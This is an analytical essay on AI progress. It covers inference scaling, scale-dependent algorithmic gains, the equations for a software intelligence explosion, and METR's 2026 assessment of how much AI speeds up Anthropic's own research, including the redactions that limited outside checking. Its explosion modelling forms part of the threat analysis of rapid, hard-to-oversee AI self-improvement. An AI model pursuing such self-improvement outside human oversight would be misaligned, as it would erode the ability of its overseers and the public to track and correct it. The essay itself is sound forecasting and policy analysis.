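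Giving a program more time to compute each answer can reduce the training it needs. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute per move in a tournament. Tillman guesses that without the extra time, it would have needed 10 to 50 times as much training to play as well.

Language models have often needed to increase their reasoning far more than people do to get the same gain. Toby Ord compared the two using data from the UK's AI Security Institute. To match the gain a person gets from thinking ten times as long, Claude Opus 4.5 needed 370 times as many tokens. Opus 4.6 needed 46 times as many, a big improvement, though the error bars are wide.

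Ord has also criticised how companies present such results. His essay on Forethought's site, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, discusses charts that plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the last, though it looks like steady progress. He thinks the charts for OpenAI's o1 and o3 show the poor scaling typical of brute force.

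A developer also pays for reasoning again with every answer, whereas it can spread training costs over all later use, as Redwood Research notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a company could get the same improvement from an extra $900 million of training or an extra 10 cents of reasoning per answer, training would be cheaper once the model had to give more than 9 billion answers.

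Ord treats this as a lasting burden on recent progress. Researchers at Epoch AI reply that the burden fades because any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that models become about three times more efficient to run each year, not counting cheaper hardware, and attributes most of this gain to distillation. At that rate, an answer that needs ten times the normal budget today will need today's normal budget in about two years.

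Both sides can be right. A customer who wants today's best capabilities can wait for the price to fall, but a developer who wants to keep advancing the frontier through longer reasoning has to multiply the budget at each step. Ord's point therefore matters more for the pace of progress.

Redwood Research adds that costs can rise without returns getting worse. If a model costs $2 for a job that takes a person one hour and $16 for one that takes eight, its cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. Compute is making up for missing ability only when the cost rises for the same job. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger models could solve harder arithmetic and algorithmic puzzles, but found no strong evidence that they reasoned more efficiently.

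### Inventions that need scale

Some evidence suggests that compute and better methods, treated so far as alternatives, are closely tied together. The Epoch AI essay starts by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

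A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, which is still far below 22,000.

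They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size to see whether the gap stayed the same. It didn't. For each design they fitted

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

with L for loss, C for compute and a floor of 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The current text of the paper puts its advantage at 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one, close to the 6 and 26 times in an earlier text. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

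Such an invention is *scale-dependent*. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another example, multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Layer normalization, by contrast, helped at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

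| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent inventions account for 88% of the gain. This also makes it hard to state a single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. In one projection, a series of ever larger Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but shows no annual gain compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, because its advantage over that model is twofold at every size.

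### What happens if compute stops growing

If this account is right, a company that enlarges its training runs gets algorithmic progress without inventing anything, because its existing methods become more valuable. That supports the substitution argument, but the gains stop when the training runs stop growing, so a shortage of compute would slow both factors in effective compute. Forethought estimated the size of the effect from the earlier version of the paper. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that would still have come from the switch to the Transformer.

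A compute shortage might also cause researchers to miss the next big invention. They may drop a method that works well only in large runs because it looks mediocre in a small test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found other improvements. The paper also cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this suggests that efficiency can improve quickly without larger runs. That result is hard to reconcile with the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small models, though the difference may partly reflect how hard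 people have worked on matching GPT-2's loss.

The evidence for scale dependence also relies on a long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, or 10^17 for the LSTMs, and the estimates for recent models extrapolate the trends by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two main inventions still accounted for most of it, so the ranking is more reliable than the total. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might perform closer to a Transformer.

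Gundlach and colleagues probably also understate how much gains depend on scale because of other things they left out. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times at large scale, still growing with compute. Forethought also suspects that reasoning training depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this properly.

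### The case for better data

The main rival explanation is that the training data improved. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the most compute, six years of improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in model design over the same period made it 3.7 times as efficient.

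The two gains again overlapped. Patel and Han's combined figure is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains, 12 and 3.7, would give 44.

This doesn't refute the scale-dependent account, because 10^19 operations may be too few for the newer designs to show their value. Patel and Han acknowledge this, and argue that better designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right, but that improvements in data better explain recent progress, since capabilities improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew.

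The explanations lead to different forecasts. If data drove most of the gains, progress could continue for a while even if compute stopped growing. But most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were better selections from the same web scrape, and better selection can only improve results so much when the stock of data is fixed. They did not test whether synthetic data can extend that stock.

The annual estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

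| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining, across published models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (2 to 50) | Capability on many benchmarks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 times | Training needed to match GPT-2's loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Loss, with compute growing as it did historically |
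| Patel and Han | 1.6 times | Easy benchmarks, at 10^19 operations |

The lowest figure comes from a controlled experiment and the highest from comparisons between real models, which also differ in unrecorded ways. Parker Whitfill has argued that such differences could make Ho's 2024 growth rate up to nine times too high. But none of the figures fully covers reasoning training, where much of the recent progress took place. A range of about two to ten times a year seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely if compute stops growing.

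### What compute has not been shown to buy

The cases where more compute has made up for slow progress elsewhere all depend on some way to tell a good result from a bad one. Text predictions can be checked against the actual next word, competition mathematics against an answer key, and Go moves by who wins the game. Tillman expects longer reasoning to help most in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress. Without a way to check, a model that thinks ten times as long may spend the extra time on a bad idea.

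Slow progress in research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is hard to make up for with more compute. Forethought points out that there is abundant data on code but much less that demonstrates good research taste. People often learn whether a research direction was a good choice only months or years later. More compute allows many attempts at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait to learn from each one.

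The same problem is worse for physical experiments. If a drug trial takes two years, a sponsor can run only five in sequence in a decade, however much compute it has. Compute can help researchers choose better trials or replace some with simulations. Cutting a programme from ten sequential trials to five would save ten years, but the remaining five would still take ten years.

Forethought answers that AI researchers working inside a data centre could invent a learning method that needs as few examples as people do. A system using it would need only a few messy examples of each job, which companies could gather in months. The essay argues that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do, as when one method mastered both chess and Go. This is a fair reply to a shortage of examples, but nobody has yet built such a method. Even a system that could learn from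 a single two-year experiment would still have to wait two years for the result.

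## When AI research would speed itself up: the formal condition

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, so better software can do some of the research needed to improve it further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether this loop could make progress faster and faster even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software means more AI researchers, which speeds progress up, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows it down.

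### The threshold

Economists describe both forces with one equation, adapted from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1 and labour stays constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

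Now suppose AI can do all the research. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = c·A for some constant c. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it continues but slows. The ratio r, called the *returns to research effort*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

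Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 15 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |

(With β at 1, an r of 1.2 needs a λ of 1.2, which is above the usual limit. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, the ratio is 0.89 and ten doublings take 3.1 years.)

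Even if r is below 1, software could improve very quickly for a few years. Forethought expects that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would raise the growth rate at once, whatever r is. Suppose progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast and r is 0.7. The growth rate then declines, but it takes about two years to return to its old level. By then software is about 2,000 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

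### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

Researchers can't observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate their ratio, r. If efficiency (A) has grown at a steady rate while research effort (L) also grew, the added effort must have offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

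Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects earlier estimates and adds a new one:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields (Forethought) | none | 1–4 |
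| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates cluster around 1 because efficiency and research staff have grown at similarly fast rates. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and staff at leading companies 2.36-fold, so r, the ratio of the logarithms, is 1.07. Small changes in what counts as research effort can move r across the threshold. If computing power for experiments is included, Tadepalli's figures give an r of 0.8. If research effort is instead measured by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew only about 23% a year, r is over 4.

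The efficiency figure is even less certain. Tadepalli's baseline averages four sources. The highest, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, would give an r of about 1.4 on its own. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, would give 0.1 because it counts only the gains that don't depend on larger training runs. That low figure deserves more than its one-sixth weight in the average, because the question is what happens when compute stops growing. On the other hand, most of these estimates leave out new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, which Forethought thinks may be the larger part of software progress.

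### Adding compute for experiments

The equation so far treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L with a combination of labour and research compute, using the elasticity formula from the discussion of bottlenecks. With research compute fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution:

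| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get *easier* to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the bottom row's condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. The middle row's condition is also stricter than it looks. In a forum discussion, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If those shares reflect the weights, γ is 0.59 and r must exceed 2.4, higher than every central estimate above.

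### Davidson and his critics

Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software explosion. They cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that at this value a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency rose tenfold. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculates the maximum speed-up over today's pace of progress, assuming unlimited AI labour and today's compute. The table also shows the speed-up from a thousandfold increase in labour, with equal weights on both inputs.

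| Elasticity | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible because unlimited superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He also objects that economists measured these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median.

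He also argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Labour and experiments then double together, so the condition is again that r is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Better software doesn't make more of these experiments possible, because the largest runs use the better software too. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments that the world's compute could support has fallen over the past decade, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, and progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.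 It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, at which a growing workforce could have made up for a moderate fall in the number of experiments.

Commenters on the essay raised another objection to the formula, based on how the inputs to AI research have grown. Since 2012, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. Neither has happened. Davidson accepted this as an argument against low elasticities for raw compute, but pointed out that it doesn't refute the near-frontier version, because the number of large experiments has changed much less.

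Davidson gives roughly the most weight to a simpler point, that there may be several routes to much better AI, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments, and only one has to work. He puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. A value below 1 mathematically rules out an explosion that continues indefinitely, but progress could still become many times faster before the limit mattered. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

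### Two estimates from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Their method relies on the idea that when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will buy much more compute per employee.

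With raw research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were good substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means no substitution at all. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share on compute, which looks like a switch to a cheaper input if compute is measured in operations, but like spending more on an input they couldn't replace if it is measured in large experiments.

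Neither number can carry much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and the second estimate can't show how companies traded experiments for staff. They warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile as well. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of 1, where their own model makes an explosion implausible. (The practical difference may be small, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 allows progress to become about 300 times as fast.)

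The elasticity may also change as AI takes over more of the work. Whitfill notes that if it started above 1 and later fell below 1, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

### How strong the loop is now

Full automation is a simplifying assumption, and Cunningham and colleagues drop it. In their September 2026 paper, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort alongside people. A loop is as strong as the product of its links, so progress sustains its own acceleration if

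r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. The analysis set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, it used the relationship between compute and the ECI, in which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those points would have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

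The observed gain was below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, or 9% per point, but passing the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

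That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models in Tadepalli's list, the threshold falls to about 8% per point and the reported uplift just exceeds it. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves, and a twofold uplift would amount to only 4% per point.

They also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly. If that is typical, running more copies of current models adds little, and the feedback loop depends on making the models better.

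The paper also allows for temporary "growth spurts". If a program that is already 50% efficient can become at most twice as fast, AI that excels at this kind of optimisation speeds up progress only until those gains run out. Other feedback loops could strengthen the main one. For example, better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute, so the assumption of fixed hardware gets less realistic the longer an acceleration lasts.

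### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the basic equation, AI labour is a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 paper therefore separates *efficiency*, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

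An explosion then needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while the tasks left to people hold everything back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each has its own version of r:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

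Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Both returns must exceed 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

The efficiency return is 1.07, as in the earlier table. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. METR's horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

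Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of them, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A firmer result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

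The capability return is probably less certain than this suggests. The 60% figure relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so an AI system may have a long horizon on them and still be unable to choose a research direction. If people still have to do work like that, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than the horizon implies. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which is the main point of dispute between Davidson and his critics.

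The two 2026 papers can both be right, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli works out the strength it approaches as AI takes over more tasks. The gain in research effort per ECI point could rise from 9% to more than 15% simply because people have less left to do. But r is so close to 1 that even a modest shortage of experiments could keep the loop below the threshold.

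## What the records of AI companies show about research speed

Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development depends on figures that only AI companies hold, such as the scores of unreleased models and the amount of compute the companies spend on experiments. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of such figures from Anthropic, and OpenAI published records of how often its agents succeed at real research tasks.

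### METR at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

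The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After looking at all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

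Public releases up to mid-2026 fitted a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR added three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. These make a lasting change look more plausible. Anthropic's fit from April, with the break at Opus 4.5, implied a ratio of 1.86. METR got nearly the same ratio with half a year of extra data, so the newer models seem to have stayed on the steeper line.

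### How firm the doubling is

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint that the ECI's spacing comes from its formula matters much more for this ratio of two slopes than for the overall shape of the chart.

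The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high, while the second would be a reason to rely on Anthropic's data alone.

Some evidence supports the first reading. METR warns that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic had lagged behind its rivals on the ECI before Mythos. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the frontier moves only a little faster. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and notes that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

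The published numbers alone support a speed-up of perhaps 1.4 to 2 times. The case for the upper end depends on evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### What caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, and a change big enough to explain a doubling would have been hard to miss. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and contributing half of all progress, it would have had to grow about 90-fold a year to double the overall pace by itself.

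This rules out only one alternative explanation, since Anthropic could also have hired more people or given them more compute for experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam mentions in his essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

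METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If progress runs at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the extra, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies it by about 1.7. If progress instead runs at 1.4 times the old pace, the all-developer figure, AI multiplies the pace by only 1.3. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

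The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI still helps mostly in this way. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

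METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments, though Anthropic redacted the details. This is evidence against the strict bottleneck argument, at least for one company over one year. But METR is not confident in the finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data.

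### Evidence that outsiders can't check

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it.

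Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

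The process had smaller problems too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

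Any bias could run in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, but its safety policy has a threshold at double speed, which gave it a reason to look slower. METR, at least, doesn't seem to have expected this result. It writes that a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of compute. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

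### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public estimates of AI's effect on its progress rose through 2026. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and loosely worded.

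In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. METR read a private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

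Readers of the public version couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant something closer to 1.97 or to 1.2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

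The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, also moved towards METR's. Zvi gives at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. After the assessment came out, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

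In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR compared the present with a period that may have been unusually slow, so a doubling of that pace doesn't by itself meet the threshold.

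### From double progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one input. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in four steps.

| Step | Main assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right, and AI is the cause | 2 times |
| Better methods | Training compute keeps growing at its old pace | 2–3 times |
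| Researchers' labour | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally | 4–9 times |
| Labour needed today | Months of faster progress have used up easy ideas | about 10 times |

In the second step, better methods have to make up for training compute, which is still growing at its old rate. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

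The third step uses an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. Tripling the rate with labour alone takes 9 times the labour. At an elasticity of 0.71, one of the values in Davidson's table of maximum speed-ups, the range of 4–9 becomes roughly 5–23. If Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments faster than before, researchers needed less help from AI. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but not necessarily in compute for experiments.

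Cotra doesn't derive the last step from a formula, but the equation for research returns gives a rough check. Suppose methods used to improve threefold a year, then improved at 2.5 times that pace for six months. They are now 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been on the old trend, and further improvements are harder to find. If returns to research effort (r) are 1, the uplift needed to keep up the faster pace rises from 6 to about 32. If r is 1.89, the value Tadepalli lists for language models, it rises to about 15. If better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues, the required uplifts fall to about 14 and 7 respectively. Ten is therefore a reasonable guess within a very wide range, which fits Cotra's warning that substantially more or less is plausible.

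A tenfold uplift here means that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. That is more than giving each researcher a team of ten would achieve, because ten people can't do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra therefore doubts that Anthropic could have reached this speed by hiring.

The result is very sensitive to the first step. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, the same calculation gives an uplift of only about 2.5 before the last step, assuming methods supply half of progress.

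### Twelve times or three

Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's work doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain for the whole company. Someone who does ten extra small tasks a day may feel ten times as productive even if none of those tasks would have been worth doing by hand. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

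Redwood Research had similar doubts about the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview, and thought a gain of that size very unlikely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. A poll result of 12 does little to answer this objection, because it may have the same fault.

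Code gives a more objective starting point. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers each merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out the uplift that such an increase implies. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model

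uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

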